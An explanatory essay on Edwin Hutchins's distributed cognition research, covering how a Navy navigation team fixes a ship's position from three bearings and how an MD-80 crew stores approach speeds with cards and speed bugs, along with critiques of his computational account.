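# How Ship Navigation Teams and Airline Cockpits Divide a Computation among People and Instruments

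## What did the ship and cockpit studies set out to find?

Distributed cognition is the view that a system of people and tools can remember, compute and decide, and that researchers can study those processes at the level of the whole system. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it in the 1980s and 1990s from fieldwork on the navigation bridges of US Navy ships and in the cockpits of commercial airliners.

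Both studies look at a calculation that people carry out at work. On a ship, a team plots the vessel's position on a chart by sighting landmarks. In a cockpit, two pilots work out how slowly the airplane can safely fly as it comes in to land, then keep track of those speeds as they slow down. Hutchins originally went to sea to study how individuals think on the job. He came to think that studying one person's mind could not explain how either job gets done, because so much of the work happens between people and in their instruments.

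### The fieldwork

Hutchins trained as a cognitive anthropologist, studying how culture and thought affect each other. In 1975 and 1976 he was in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, studying how people reason in public litigation. In *Studying Cognition in the Wild*, a short account of his career, he recounts that he then built a model of traditional Micronesian navigation, mostly from published descriptions, and later worked for the US Navy, making computer-based training systems for steam propulsion and radar navigation. He was also an experienced racing yacht navigator.

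Hutchins ended up on the bridge of a Navy ship more or less by accident. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995), his main book on the subject, describes a day in November 1980 when the ship was sailing from the North Pacific to Seattle. He had spent most of the week below the waterline with the people who ran the boilers. One chief technician told him that in 21 years on Navy ships he had never been on deck when a ship arrived at or left a port. Hutchins went up to the bridge for his last few hours, partly for the air. His professional excuse was to see where the flurry of engine orders near the dock came from. He logged 61 engine and helm commands in 75 minutes, but the navigation team interested him more.

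The project began in the summer of 1984, when Hutchins was a civilian scientist at the Navy Personnel Research and Development Center in San Diego. After two successful projects, the laboratory let him study whatever he liked. He chose "naturally situated cognition", his term for thought as it occurs in ordinary working life, and at first he meant to study individuals. He decided to explain the team instead only after his first period at sea. The idea of distributed cognition came out of his observations on the ship, so they are better read as the source of a hypothesis than as a test of it.

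Navigation suited the purpose well because an observer can watch the same task done by one person and by a team. According to Seifert and Hutchins in *Learning from Error*, one person navigates a Navy ship alone most of the time, but a team takes over when the ship enters or leaves port because the calculations may exceed what any individual can do. They observed both aboard several ships during real operations. They took notes every time, made extensive audio recordings aboard two ships, and made both audio and video recordings aboard another. The conversations in Hutchins's book are transcripts of such recordings, with the names changed.

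In 1989 Hutchins turned to airliners. He began the work with Donald Norman, a colleague he calls his mentor in *Distributed Cognition in Aviation*, and NASA's Ames Research Center paid for it. By the time of *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), he had observed more than 100 flights from the cockpit, on old and new aircraft, on domestic and transoceanic routes, with American and foreign airlines. He held a commercial pilot certificate with multiengine and instrument ratings, and had completed the full transition course for the Boeing 747-400 and the classroom part of the training for two other airliners. He also analyzed audio and video recordings of crews in high-fidelity simulators, read the operations and training manuals, and interviewed pilots.

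This is a lot of training for an anthropologist, but the method requires it. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) call the method cognitive ethnography, which means closely observing people at work, with attention to how information moves among them and their tools. An observer who cannot fly will see a pilot glance at a dial but won't know what the pilot learned from it.

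The evidence is better on what crews do than on why it works. Hutchins ran no controlled comparison at sea. His cockpit paper gives what he describes as a somewhat stylized account of a single procedure, because he thought real transcripts would overwhelm readers who do not fly. Hollan and colleagues admit that several explanations often fit what they observe. For example, experienced navigators report that they feel a compass direction in their bodies as well as think of it as a number, so that when they face northeast, a direction of 135 degrees feels off to the right. This feeling seems to have been involved in some of the mistakes that navigators caught, but observation alone can't show whether it helped them catch the mistakes. Hollan and colleagues propose an experiment with expert navigators to find out.

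### The unit of analysis

A unit of analysis is the thing whose behavior a researcher is trying to explain. In cognitive psychology it is nearly always a person. The psychologist asks how that person represents information internally and what processes transform it. Cognitive anthropologists had adopted the same unit, with the guiding question "What does a person have to know?" Hutchins objected that this question leaves out how people use what they know and the surroundings in which they use it.

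He kept the psychologist's questions about representations and processes, but asked them about the crew and its tools together. One advantage is that a researcher can observe many of a cockpit's representations directly, whereas a psychologist has to infer what is in someone's head. These representations include figures on a printed card, numbers that one pilot reads aloud to the other, and the positions of the speed bugs, movable markers that the pilots set on the airspeed dial. A researcher can follow a number from one of these places to the next.

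Following the numbers is close to what Hutchins means by computation. Perry's *Some simple definitions in Distributed Cognition (DCog)* quotes the book's definition of computation as "the propagation of representational state across representational media". A medium is anything that can carry information, such as a dial, a spoken number, a pencil line or a person's memory. Its representational state is its condition at a given moment, insofar as somebody can interpret that condition as standing for something. In the fix cycle, the routine by which a navigation team finds its position, the direction of a lighthouse becomes a number on a scale, then a spoken report, then an entry in a record, then a line on the chart. Each step carries the information into a new medium, until it is in a form that shows where the ship is.

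The definition uses the same terms for events inside and outside the head. Hutchins does not commit to a particular account of how the computations inside each person work. He also sees people as more than computing parts. Rank and the way the military forms its members' identities affect who talks to whom on the bridge and how, and therefore where information goes.

The task limits what the definition covers, which might otherwise seem too broad because information moves from medium to medium almost everywhere. Hutchins took from the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria the notion of a functional system, a set of people, skills and tools assembled to perform one task. When someone multiplies two long numbers with a pencil, the functional system includes the hand, the paper, the layout in columns and the multiplication tables the person memorized at school. If the person switches to a calculator,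 the task and the answer stay the same and the person is no better at arithmetic, but the system now relies on keying in digits correctly instead of on the memorized tables.

Hutchins makes the same argument about speed bugs, which other researchers had called memory aids. In his view, they don't change the pilot's memory but allow a different set of processes to do the job. When he writes that a cockpit "remembers", he means that the crew creates a representational state, the cockpit preserves it, and the crew later uses it to organize what they do. Readers can accept this description even if they find it odd to credit a cockpit with memory, and it is all they need to study how a crew divides its work.

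Hutchins also makes a stronger claim in the book. He argues that groups must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing the individuals, because those properties depend on how the group is organized. He explored this with a computer simulation of communities of small neural networks that communicate with one another, and found that more communication is not always better. The simulation shows that the amount of communication can change how a group performs, an effect of the group's organization that could not be found by studying one member. It cannot settle anything about sailors.

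Hutchins credits James March and Herbert Simon with introducing the study of organizations as cognitive systems in 1958, and says his own work is new in its attention to physical media and to how representations pass between them. Later scholars have mostly viewed the approach favorably. In a Polish article, *Hutchins w obronie interdyscyplinarnych badań nad poznaniem*, Miłkowski and Wachowski call distributed cognition probably anthropology's most important and lasting contribution to the theoretical tools of cognitive science. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, a more critical response from aviation research, treats the move beyond the individual pilot as an advance but finds that Hutchins's paper still falls short of describing the cockpit as a system.

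### Marr's three levels

Hutchins described what a crew computes using a scheme from David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision. Marr thought that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three descriptions of it. Adding 47 and 38 on paper can illustrate them.

- The computational level covers what the device computes and why. Here that is the sum, 85, together with the rules that any sum has to obey, such as that the order of the numbers makes no difference.
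- The level of representation and algorithm covers the notation and the procedure. Most people write the numbers in columns and start from the right: 7 and 8 make 15, write the 5, carry the 1, then add 1, 4 and 3 to get 8.
- The implementation level covers the physical form, in this case pencil marks, a hand and a little short-term memory.

The levels constrain each other only loosely. Someone who adds 47 and 38 on an abacus also gets 85, and so does someone who writes the numbers as XLVII and XXXVIII, though the procedure for combining Roman numerals is different.

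Marr had the brain in mind, but Hutchins applied the levels to navigation and argued that a single description at the computational level covers every known technical form of it. *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 2*, a course guide to that chapter from the University of California, San Diego, explains the description in terms of constraints. A line of position is a line that the ship must be somewhere on. A second line that crosses the first narrows the possible positions to one point.

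Below that level, traditions differ greatly. Western navigators picture a ship moving across a chart of fixed islands, while Micronesian navigators treat the vessel as stationary and the islands as moving around it. A reviewer in Times Higher Education remarked that this method looks paradoxical to Westerners, even though navigators reliably find land with it.

Computing a ship's position requires lines that cross, but the geometry doesn't determine how many sailors do the work or whether the same sailor takes the sightings and draws the lines. Two crews could compute the same position and divide the labor quite differently, so something other than the mathematics must explain a particular division. Hutchins looked for the explanation in history. The UCSD guide emphasizes that the units and frames of reference Western navigators use depend on a series of events that could have turned out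 differently.

### Designed and evolved decomposition

Decomposition is the division of a task into subtasks that different workers or tools perform. In a designed decomposition, someone works out the division in advance, as a coach does when assigning the legs of a relay race. An evolved decomposition arises through many local adjustments, without anyone planning the whole, and people keep it because it works. Two people who have cooked together for twenty years usually divide the work this way.

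Hutchins notes that federal regulations or airline policy mandate virtually all the cockpit practices he describes. These rules show that somebody prescribed the division of labor, but not whether somebody designed it. Whoever wrote them may have worked out the division from first principles or copied what good crews were already doing.

Even a planned division of labor can be useful for reasons the planner never considered. When the pilot flying (the one controlling the aircraft) wants to extend the wing flaps, he or she calls out the setting and the other pilot moves the handle. Hutchins thinks the original purpose was probably to let the pilot flying keep hold of the controls, because the nose tends to pitch up or down as the flaps move. The arrangement also gives the other pilot a moment to check that the speed is right for that setting, which Hutchins regards as a side effect.

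The ship's bridge also has both planned and unplanned ways of catching errors. The plotter draws three lines of position, although two would be enough to locate the ship, and Seifert and Hutchins say the procedure is designed this way to expose mistakes. They also noticed that novices start by taking sightings and later move up to plotting, so the person who handles the information last has already done the earlier jobs. This helps the team catch errors, though apparently nobody intended it to.

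People also find unplanned uses for individual tools. Airline pilots routinely leave the test pattern showing on the weather radar to remind themselves that a final fuel transfer is in progress. Hollan and colleagues report this example and say they have documented many others in aviation and ship navigation, all of which only observation could have uncovered. They describe culture as a process that "accumulates partial solutions to frequently encountered problems".

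The unplanned benefits in these examples may be luck. Navies might put novices on the sightings simply because that is the easiest job, and the arrangement would then help catch errors whether or not that benefit was a reason the practice lasted. To call a decomposition evolved in the full sense, one needs evidence that people kept it because it worked. That evidence can come from a historical record or from watching a new division of labor form. Hutchins was able to watch one form when a ship's gyrocompass, the powered compass that feeds the sighting instruments, failed.

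AI researchers also ask how much of a good decomposition someone can plan in advance. Ought's *Factored Cognition* proposes dividing a difficult problem into small, mostly independent pieces, each done by a worker who does not know the big picture. Machine-learning systems then learn to imitate those pieces so that developers can apply them repeatedly. Ships' bridges and cockpits are a relevant test because their crews already get dependable answers from people who each do a limited part. However, crew members can overhear one another, and the senior ones have done the junior jobs, while workers in factored cognition are meant to manage mostly without such context.

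## How does a navigation team fix a ship's position?

The main ship in Hutchins's book is an amphibious helicopter transport he calls the USS *Palau*, and the book follows its navigation team through San Diego harbor. Near land, the Navy uses the full team, an arrangement it calls Sea and Anchor Detail. Up to ten people then take part, usually completing one fix every three minutes, according to Charles Bazerman's summary in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of the book. They work in four connected places, which the University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles*, a short account based on the book, lists as the charthouse, the pilothouse and a sighting position on each side of the ship.

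A ship moving at 12 knots covers about 1,200 yards in the three minutes between fixes, and in a narrow channel the nearest hazard may be only 300 yards away. The 300-yard figure comes from Grabski's *Proposal for a Real Time Automated Close Coastal and Harbor Navigation System* (1977), a master's thesis by a Navy lieutenant who knew the same routine firsthand. Grabski wanted a computer to do part of the work, so he had some reason to emphasize how slow the manual method was. But his description is a useful check on Hutchins's, because he wrote it several years before Hutchins went to sea and had no interest in theories of cognition.

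### What three bearings determine

A bearing gives direction but not distance. If a lighthouse bears 225 degrees (southwest) from the ship, the line of position runs northeast from the lighthouse, and the ship could be 500 yards or five miles along it. A bearing on a second landmark determines where along the line the ship is.

To see how the geometry works, put the ship at the origin of a grid, with x counting yards to the east and y counting yards to the north. Three landmarks surround it, each 2,000 yards away:

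- A has a true bearing of 000 (due north), so it is at (0, 2000).
- B has a true bearing of 090 (due east), so it is at (2000, 0).
- C has a true bearing of 225 (southwest), so it is at (−1414, −1414).

For a landmark at (p, q) with bearing θ, the line of position is (x − p) cos θ = (y − q) sin θ. This line is x = 0 for A, y = 0 for B and y = x for C. All three lines pass through (0, 0), where the ship is.

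If the sailor who sights C reads 228° instead of 225°, the plotter's line through C swings by three degrees and misses the ship by 2,000 × sin 3°, or about 105 yards. It crosses the line from A about 141 yards south of the ship and the line from B about 156 yards east. The three lines now form a right triangle with legs of those lengths instead of meeting at a point.

The legs are longer than 105 yards because the faulty line crosses the other two at a slant. The length of each leg is the 105-yard miss divided by the sine of the crossing angle, which is 48 degrees for the first and 42 for the second. The position error grows quickly at much smaller angles. At 15 degrees, the same misreading would move the crossing point by about 400 yards. Landmarks that are well spread around the horizon therefore give a more reliable fix. Nearby landmarks are also better than distant ones, because the same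 error in degrees comes to fewer yards.

The example also shows how the third line exposes a mistake. With only the lines from A and C, the plotter would place the ship 141 yards south of its true position, and nothing on the chart would look wrong. Adding the line from B lets the plotter see that the bearings disagree, but not which one is wrong. The same triangle would appear if the ship were at the eastern corner and someone had read the bearing to A as 000 when it was 355.5, or if the ship were at the southern corner and someone had read the bearing to B as 090 when it was 086.

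The three lines often do not quite meet at a single point, even when everyone has done the job well. Grabski writes that they usually form "a (hopefully) small triangle" and leaves the navigator to judge the most probable position. In the example, the ship is at one corner of the triangle, about 70 yards from the middle, which would be a natural place to plot it.

### One cycle, from the landmarks to the chart

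In each cycle, the navigator selects landmarks, and the bearing recorder passes the choice to the sailors who will take the bearings. They talk over sound-powered phones, which need no outside electricity because the speaker's voice generates the current. The recorder stands beside the navigator and the plotter and, in Grabski's account, directs the team. Each landmark usually gets a letter of the alphabet to keep the written record simple. At this stage, the information consists of a symbol on the chart and a letter that stands for it.

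The sailors who take the bearings are called pelorus operators, after the stand that holds their sighting instrument. The *Palau* had two, one on each side of the ship. The operator has to match the letter to something in view, perhaps one tower among several. Grabski did not try to automate this part of the job, because in 1977 he thought it impractical to build a machine that could tell a church steeple from a smokestack.

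Hutchins describes the identification of landmarks as possibly a "direct reconciliation of the chart and the world". In Keller and Bazerman's symposium, the sociologist Bruno Latour objects that nothing about it is direct. He writes that the landmarks at the tip of Point Loma, at the entrance to San Diego Bay, are there because of the map, and that the same body of nautical engineers and cartographers put them there. Latour is right about purpose-built marks like these. The sailor can match them to the chart more easily because other people have already made that part of the coast resemble it. His objection applies less obviously to a church steeple, which somebody built for another reason and a cartographer later found useful.

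Three bearings make a proper fix only if they are taken at the same moment. A member of the team warns the others that a fix is coming and then says "mark" at the exact moment, and everyone on the circuit has to act on the word at once. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of Hutchins's 1990 chapter, mentions that he used a metronome as a metaphor for the regular beat of this work.

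On the mark, the pelorus operator sights the landmark through an alidade, a sight that turns on top of a compass dial. In a telescopic alidade, prisms bring the dial's scale into view, so the operator can read the bearing without moving away from the eyepiece. The gyrocompass keeps the dial aligned with true north, so the reading is a true bearing and needs no correction. The *Palau*'s team lost this advantage when the gyrocompass failed.

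In the example, the operator points the alidade at C, which turns the landmark's direction into a position on the scale, and reads off the number 225. Bazerman stresses that this job is narrow. The operator has to recognize the landmark, read the scale at the right moment and find a gap on the phone line to report the bearing, but doesn't need an overall picture of where the ship is. Seifert and Hutchins go further, saying that the bearing may be no more than a string of three digits to the operator. The task doesn't require the operator to think of 225 as southwest.

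The operator then says the number over the phone. The sound lasts a second or so, and after that the listeners have only what they remember. The recorder writes the number in the bearing log, which Grabski calls the Bearing Book, while repeating it aloud so that the plotter can begin. St Andrews distinguishes between transient and permanent records on the bridge. The alidade's reading is transient, because it changes as soon as the operator turns to another landmark. If the recorder misheard the number, the original reading is then lost unless the operator still remembers it.

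The plotter turns the number back into a direction with a hoey, a protractor with a movable arm. Setting the arm to 225 converts the digits into an angle between two pieces of plastic. The plotter then lines up the protractor with north on the chart, slides it until the edge of the arm runs through the symbol for landmark C, and draws a pencil line along that edge. After two more bearings, the chart has three lines, and the plotter marks the ship's position where they meet or nearly meet.

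At the same time, the fathometer operator reads the depth of the water, and the navigator compares it with the charted depth at the new position. This is a good check because it doesn't depend on the compass or the landmarks. Elsewhere in the ship, a separate team in the Combat Information Center plots the position by radar. In a forum thread titled *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a mariner writes that Hutchins's description matches what he saw on Navy bridges between 1972 and 1987. He adds that the radar team was there both for comparison and as an immediate backup if visibility suddenly got worse.

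The cycle isn't finished until the result reaches the people steering the ship. Grabski lists what the navigator reports to the conning officer, who gives the orders to the helm:

- where the ship is in relation to its planned track
- how close the nearest hazard is
- how far away the next turn is, and when it will come
- how the measured depth compares with the chart
- whether the radar plot agrees

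By his estimate, an experienced team could do all of this in about forty seconds, and others took a minute. A ship at 12 knots moves between 270 and 400 yards in that time, so a fix always gives a past position. Grabski adds that the conning officer, who may be busy avoiding another vessel, sometimes does not take in the report.

Between processing one fix and taking the next, the navigator tries to resolve any doubtful line from the last fix, picks new landmarks if the old ones are passing out of view, proposes changes of course or speed, and works out the set and drift, which are the direction and speed at which the current is pushing the ship. The team may take a fix every two minutes in a narrow channel and every minute close to an anchorage. If a fix takes a minute to process, a two-minute interval leaves one minute for all these other tasks.

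AcaWiki reports Hutchins's observation that the real division of labor looks very little like these official roles, because team members often help each other with their tasks. The University of St Andrews adds that the roles can shift with the weather, the ship's distance from land and who is on watch. The order of the steps varies less than who does them, since the plotter can't draw a line before somebody has taken the bearing.

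One person can also do the whole sequence without a phone circuit or a separate recorder, but still needs bearing lines that cross to fix the position. According to *Piloting*, a chapter of the handbook *The American Practical Navigator*, the navigator of a civilian vessel must often take and plot the bearings alone, and has to leave out any step that isn't essential to keeping the ship in safe water.

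### Landmarks abeam come first

A pelorus operator often has two landmarks to sight but can sight only one on the mark. The ship keeps moving during the few seconds before the operator sights the other. The navigators' rule of thumb is to sight the landmark abeam, directly off the side of the ship, first.

A landmark's bearing changes only when the ship moves across the line of sight. If the ship's speed is v, the landmark is at distance d, and the angle between the landmark and the ship's heading is φ, then the bearing changes at a rate of v sin φ / d, in radians per second. For a landmark dead ahead, sin φ is zero, so the bearing stays the same as the ship approaches. At a given distance, the bearing changes fastest when the landmark is abeam, because sin φ is then at its maximum.

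Suppose the ship in the example is heading north at 12 knots, or about 6.75 yards per second. A is now dead ahead, B is abeam on the starboard side, and C is behind the ship to port. The port operator sights C on the mark, but the starboard operator has to sight both A and B.

If the starboard operator takes A first and B ten seconds later, the ship has moved 68 yards north by the second reading, and B bears 092. All the readings are accurate, but the line from B now crosses the line from A 68 yards north of where the ship was on the mark, so the plotter gets a triangle. If the operator takes B first and A ten seconds later, A still bears 000 and the three lines meet at a point.

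Grabski states the rule a little differently. His bearing takers first shoot (sight) the object whose bearing is changing most rapidly. This usually gives the same order as shooting the landmark abeam first, but the order can differ when landmarks are at different distances. A landmark 500 yards away and 30 degrees off the bow changes its bearing twice as fast as one 2,000 yards away and abeam. The one abeam should still be shot first, because a degree of error shifts the line of position less when the landmark is close. The two effects of distance roughly cancel on the chart, so a delay of t seconds shifts the line by about v t sin φ yards, however far away the landmark is. A ten-second delay shifts it 34 yards for the near landmark and 68 for the one abeam. The beam rule is therefore the better guide for making a fix, and presumably the easier one to apply, since a sailor can see which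 landmark is abeam without estimating how fast any bearing is changing.

The *Palau*'s team had trouble applying the "beam first" rule. Hutchins discusses this problem in the book under the heading "Failure to Uncouple Shoot and Report Actions". A navigator working alone can treat sighting a landmark and writing down its bearing as one action, so the rule sets a single order for the whole task. Two operators sharing a phone circuit need separate orders for sighting and reporting, because they can sight landmarks at the same moment but must speak in turn.

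If an operator doesn't separate sighting a landmark from reporting its bearing, the sighting has to wait until the phone line is free. Suppose each report takes five seconds and the operator with the beam bearing speaks third. He then sights the landmark ten seconds after the mark, which produces the 68-yard error again. An operator may take the beam bearing late even if he followed the instruction as he understood it, by taking the beam landmark before his other one.

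Grabski's procedure avoids this. The operator takes the first object's bearing and "remembers" it, swings the sight to the next object, and reports each bearing only when the recorder asks for it. The operator must then hold one three-digit number in mind while reading another, with other people's numbers coming over the phone. The procedure replaces a timing error with a risk of forgetting, which is probably a good trade when each person has two landmarks.

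Hutchins uses a work-organization problem of this sort to argue that concepts that organize an individual's actions are often hard to apply to a group's. The meaning of "first", for example, is obvious for one person. For two people on opposite sides of a ship, it can mean the first landmark each of them sights or the first bearing anybody reports, and these require different behavior.

### What the tools change

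Hutchins extends his argument about speed bugs to every tool on the chart table. In passages that Latour quotes in Keller and Bazerman, Hutchins writes that each tool gives the user a different problem to solve, which calls for different abilities or the same abilities arranged differently. He rejects the idea that these tools are amplifiers, as people often describe them, which multiply ability as a lever multiplies the strength of an arm.

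Finding the ship's position by arithmetic requires the coordinates of the landmarks, the sine and cosine of each bearing, and a way to solve the equations two at a time. With a hoey, the plotter only has to set an arm to a number, line up two edges and notice where the pencil lines cross. Grabski, an engineer, wanted a desktop computer to calculate the position and several other quantities without a hoey, and the mathematics takes up about forty pages of his thesis.

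AcaWiki gives a second example, calculating the ship's speed. Suppose the ship has covered 1,000 yards in two and a half minutes. With pencil and paper, the navigator divides 1,000 by 2.5, multiplies by 60 to get yards per hour, and divides by the 2,025 yards in a nautical mile, which gives just under 12 knots. A calculator makes each operation easier, but the navigator still has to work out which operations to do and in what order. With a nomogram, the navigator doesn't have to work that out either, and just lays a straightedge across the distance and time on two printed scales and reads the speed where it crosses a third. Measurements taken three minutes apart also allow a shortcut, which is one reason that interval is convenient.

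According to Hutchins, the tools all let people do "the kinds of things people are good at", such as recognizing patterns and handling objects. He concludes that a person with a tool can have radically different cognitive properties from the same person alone. Latour sees this as a sharp break with Donald Norman and anyone else who thinks of a tool as standing between a person and a task. Hutchins places the tool beside the person, as one more thing to coordinate.

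One could object that this is only a disagreement about the word "amplification", since a plotter with a hoey fixes positions faster and more reliably than one without. Hutchins himself has used similar language. A note he wrote for his lab, which Cole (1996) passed on in *Hutchins/Cog Artifacts*, defines cognitive artifacts as objects that people make to aid, enhance or improve cognition. That definition is compatible with denying that tools amplify any single ability inside the person, if the improvement is in the performance of the person and tool together.

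The distinction has practical consequences because different mental tasks lead to different mistakes. A person who solves the equations may drop a minus sign or look up the wrong sine, while a plotter with a hoey may let the protractor slip or run the arm through the wrong symbol on the chart. If the hoey only amplified an ability to calculate, we would expect plotters to make the same kinds of error, but fewer of them. The distinction also matters for training. A sailor who has learned to use the hoey well can be unable to find the ship's position without it, and an instructor who thinks of the tool as improving a skill the sailor already has won't expect this.

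### Is the team computing?

Hutchins's account of the fix cycle is mostly procedural, but he also claims that the team is a computational machine whose social organization serves as its architecture. Rank, duty assignments and phone circuits determine who can send information to whom and when, as a computer's architecture does for its parts. Bazerman finds the description persuasive and calls the fix cycle a paradigmatic case of distributed cognition, since each person has a limited task and nobody is aware of everything happening.

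Graham Button's *Book Review* (1997) contains the best-known kind of objection to Hutchins's cognitive account of navigation. Button, a researcher at Xerox who studied people at work, admired the fieldwork and thought that only someone who could navigate could have described navigation so well. But he thought the book combined an ethnography with a set of appeals for cognitive science to expand into social life, and that the ethnography did not need the appeals. He argued that Hutchins's descriptions of what the navigators do would be just as convincing without the cognitive account.

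Button also pointed out that sociologists had long studied how people with different jobs act together, and had several answers. Talcott Parsons thought that people coordinate by following shared rules and norms. Harold Garfinkel thought that people design their actions so that others can observe and report what they are doing. The recorder who repeats each bearing aloud for the plotter would fit either account quite well. Button wanted to know what anyone gains by describing the same behavior in computing terms.

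He also complained, more basically, that cognitive science was wrong to treat the mind as a computer and that Hutchins was extending the mistake from minds to crews. Latour had read the book in the opposite way the year before. He took its last chapter to say that computers may be good descriptions of social and cultural systems but are bad descriptions of what goes on in a person's head. Bazerman read it similarly. In his summary, cognitive science had never modeled cognition, only the formal symbols and tools people had invented to help them think.

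If that is what Hutchins means, Button's second complaint doesn't apply to him. One can believe that sailors passing numbers to one another carry out a computation without believing anything in particular about how their brains work, which Hutchins leaves open. Button has a fair answer, though. He found little in the book to suggest that Hutchins wanted to rid cognitive science of its foundational concepts, and Hutchins does go on to describe learning and culture as cognitive processes. A reader who distrusts the computer model of the mind has reason to worry about where this leads.

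The first complaint is harder for Hutchins to answer. Grabski's thesis is a convenient test of the complaint because it gives the sort of description that Button thinks is sufficient. In a few pages it describes the roles, the order of the steps, the timing and the usual difficulties, without mentioning computation by the team. Very little seems to be missing. If the system-level account is worth having, it should explain something that Grabski's does not.

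A navigation team and a lone navigator follow procedures that look very different, since team members mostly talk and listen, and a lone navigator does neither. According to Hutchins, the same constraints fix the ship's position in both cases, but the steps that depend on one another in one person's routine become people who depend on one another in a team. He concludes that a novice who has learned whom to wait for, and who is waiting for him, has already learned part of the structure of the calculation, which a list of duties would give no reason to expect.

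Grabski's procedure includes the correct practice for beam bearings but doesn't explain why a competent team would fall into the incorrect one. Explaining the mistake requires tracking where each bearing is at every moment, whether still out in the world, in an operator's memory, on the phone line or in the log. The phone line can carry only one bearing at a time, and a bearing waiting for the line goes out of date if it is still out in the world, but not if an operator has it in memory.

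Button could accept both explanations and still say that they use only ordinary ideas, such as waiting one's turn and forgetting a number, and he would be largely right. The explanations depend on tracing information from one medium to the next and on knowing the geometry of how a delay degrades the fix, but they don't depend on calling rank an architecture. Even Latour, who was far more enthusiastic than Button, complains that Hutchins becomes vague about how people coordinate these media and falls back on calling the people "glue" or "tissue".

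Supporting the stronger claim, that a team has cognitive properties of its own, requires cases in which the group's organization changes the result while its members' abilities stay the same. The beam bearings are a modest example. Two operators can sight the right landmarks and read their scales correctly, and the plotter can draw every line accurately, but the fix will still be off by 68 yards if the operator with the beam bearing has to wait for the phone before looking.

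## How does an airline cockpit remember its approach speeds?

A navigation team uses each bearing within about a minute of taking it, but airline pilots have to keep some numbers much longer. They work out their approach speeds 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they still have time, and need them when the approach gets busy. Hutchins chose this task to show how a cockpit can store a result until the crew needs it. His example is the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a midsize jet with two pilots and an airspeed dial in front of each.

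### Why the speeds depend on weight

An airliner's wing is shaped for fast flight and produces too little lift at landing speeds, so the crew extends slats from the front edge and flaps from the back edge. These enlarge and reshape the wing so that it produces more lift at the same speed. If the airplane flies too slowly for the wing's current shape, the wing stalls, meaning it abruptly stops producing enough lift. The airplane then loses height even if the engines are at full power, and near the ground it may be too low to recover.

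A standard formula from aerodynamics gives the stalling speed in level flight:

v = √(2W / ρSC)

Here W is the airplane's weight, ρ is the density of the air, S is the area of the wing, and C is the wing's maximum lift coefficient, a measure of how well its shape turns moving air into lift. Extending the slats and flaps increases S and C, so the airplane can fly more slowly without stalling. Stalling speed rises with the square root of weight, so an airplane that is 10 percent heavier stalls at a speed about 5 percent higher.

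Pilots stay well above this speed. Each position of the slats and flaps has a minimum maneuvering speed, which includes a margin of safety. An MD-80 weighing 122,000 pounds should fly no slower than 227 knots with the slats and flaps retracted, but it can slow to 137 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees.

Extending slats and flaps early puts a heavy load on them because the air is still moving fast. Hutchins quotes one operations manual's instruction to extend them near the minimum maneuvering speed. The crew therefore has to wait until the airplane is close to each speed and then act before it gets any slower. A pilot with only a rough idea of the speeds could not do this reliably.

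The landing also has a target speed. A slow landing needs less runway and leaves less energy for the brakes to absorb, but the airplane must still be fast enough to control and to climb away if the pilots abandon the landing. Hutchins reports that people in aviation call setting these speeds a "killer" item, because missing it can cause a fatal accident. He never observed a crew fail to compute and set them.

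### Setting the bugs

While the pilot flying controls the airplane, the other pilot handles the radio, the aircraft's systems and the checklists. Hutchins calls the other pilot the "pilot not flying", though airlines now usually say "pilot monitoring". The pilot not flying prepares the landing speeds after the descent begins and before the airplane reaches 18,000 feet. The workload is light then, and the airplane is close enough to its destination for the crew to predict its landing weight.

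In Hutchins's example, a display on the center panel shows a gross weight of 121,600 pounds. The pilot not flying opens a booklet, which has a card for roughly every 2,000 pounds, to the card for 122,000. The card lists these speeds, in knots. The last column shows which ones the crew marks with a bug.

| Flaps and slats | Minimum maneuvering speed | Landing speed | Bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaps 0°, slats retracted | 227 | | 227 |
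| Flaps 0°, slats extended | 177 | | 177 |
| Flaps 11° | 155 | | |
| Flaps 15° | 152 | | 152 |
| Flaps 28° | 142 | 132 | |
| Flaps 40° | 137 | 128 | 128 |

The landing speeds are lower than the maneuvering speeds at the same flap setting, presumably because turning requires extra lift and the airplane flies almost straight on final approach.

The pilots do no arithmetic. Each card lists a weight and its speeds together, so a pilot who finds the right weight has also found the right speeds. By the square-root rule, rounding up by 400 pounds changes the landing speed by only about a fifth of a knot, and using the next card in the booklet would change it by only one knot. But a crew that opened the booklet at 112,000 pounds by mistake would aim for a landing speed about five knots too low.

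The pilot not flying posts the open booklet just below the weight display, where both pilots can see it, then reads the speeds aloud and slides four black markers, called bugs, into place on the rim of the airspeed dial. The pilot flying repeats the speeds and sets the four bugs on the other dial to match. Four bugs can mark only half of the card's eight speeds. The crew sets no bug at 155, which is only three knots from 152, and none at 132, because in this example it plans to land with the flaps at 40 degrees.

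Setting a bug takes more mental effort than finding the card because the pilot has to hold a number in mind while looking for its place on a scale where many tick marks are unnumbered. Hutchins cites earlier research suggesting that swapped digits are probably the most common mistake. A pilot who reads several speeds before setting any of them has more to remember and could forget more if interrupted.

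Ten to fifteen minutes later, the crew starts using the bugs. The airplane must slow to 250 knots before descending through 10,000 feet, a rule that gives pilots more time to see the small, slow aircraft that fly lower. At about 7,000 feet above the airport, the crew begins slowing to speeds that require slats and flaps. As the needle nears the bug at 227, the pilot flying calls for the slats, and the pilot not flying moves the flap handle to the position with the matching label. They do the same for each later change and select the final flap setting at about 1,000 feet.

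The crew also makes checks during the approach. Some airlines require both pilots to confirm that the slats have extended before the airplane slows past the first bug. On final approach, the checklist requires each pilot to compare the bugs on the two dials with each other and with the card. The standard answer is "set and cross-checked". Hutchins says a more complete answer includes the speeds themselves, which is presumably harder to give out of habit.

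### How long each copy lasts

By this stage the cockpit contains several copies of the landing speed, which differ in how long they last and how the crew might lose them.

| Medium | How long it holds the speeds | How the crew could lose them |
|---|---|---|
| Booklet of cards | The working life of the airplane | By misplacing the booklet, though the operating manual contains a backup |
| Open card | The rest of the flight | By turning the page |
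| Spoken numbers | A second or two | By not listening at the time |
| Speed bugs | Until a pilot moves them | By moving one accidentally, which is unlikely |
| Each pilot's memory | Unknown | Through interruptions and other tasks, especially similar ones |

The more durable media suit the information they hold. The relation between weight and speed stays the same for as long as the airplane is in service, so a printed card can hold it. The speeds for a particular landing change from flight to flight, so the crew needs something that stays in place until they reset it.

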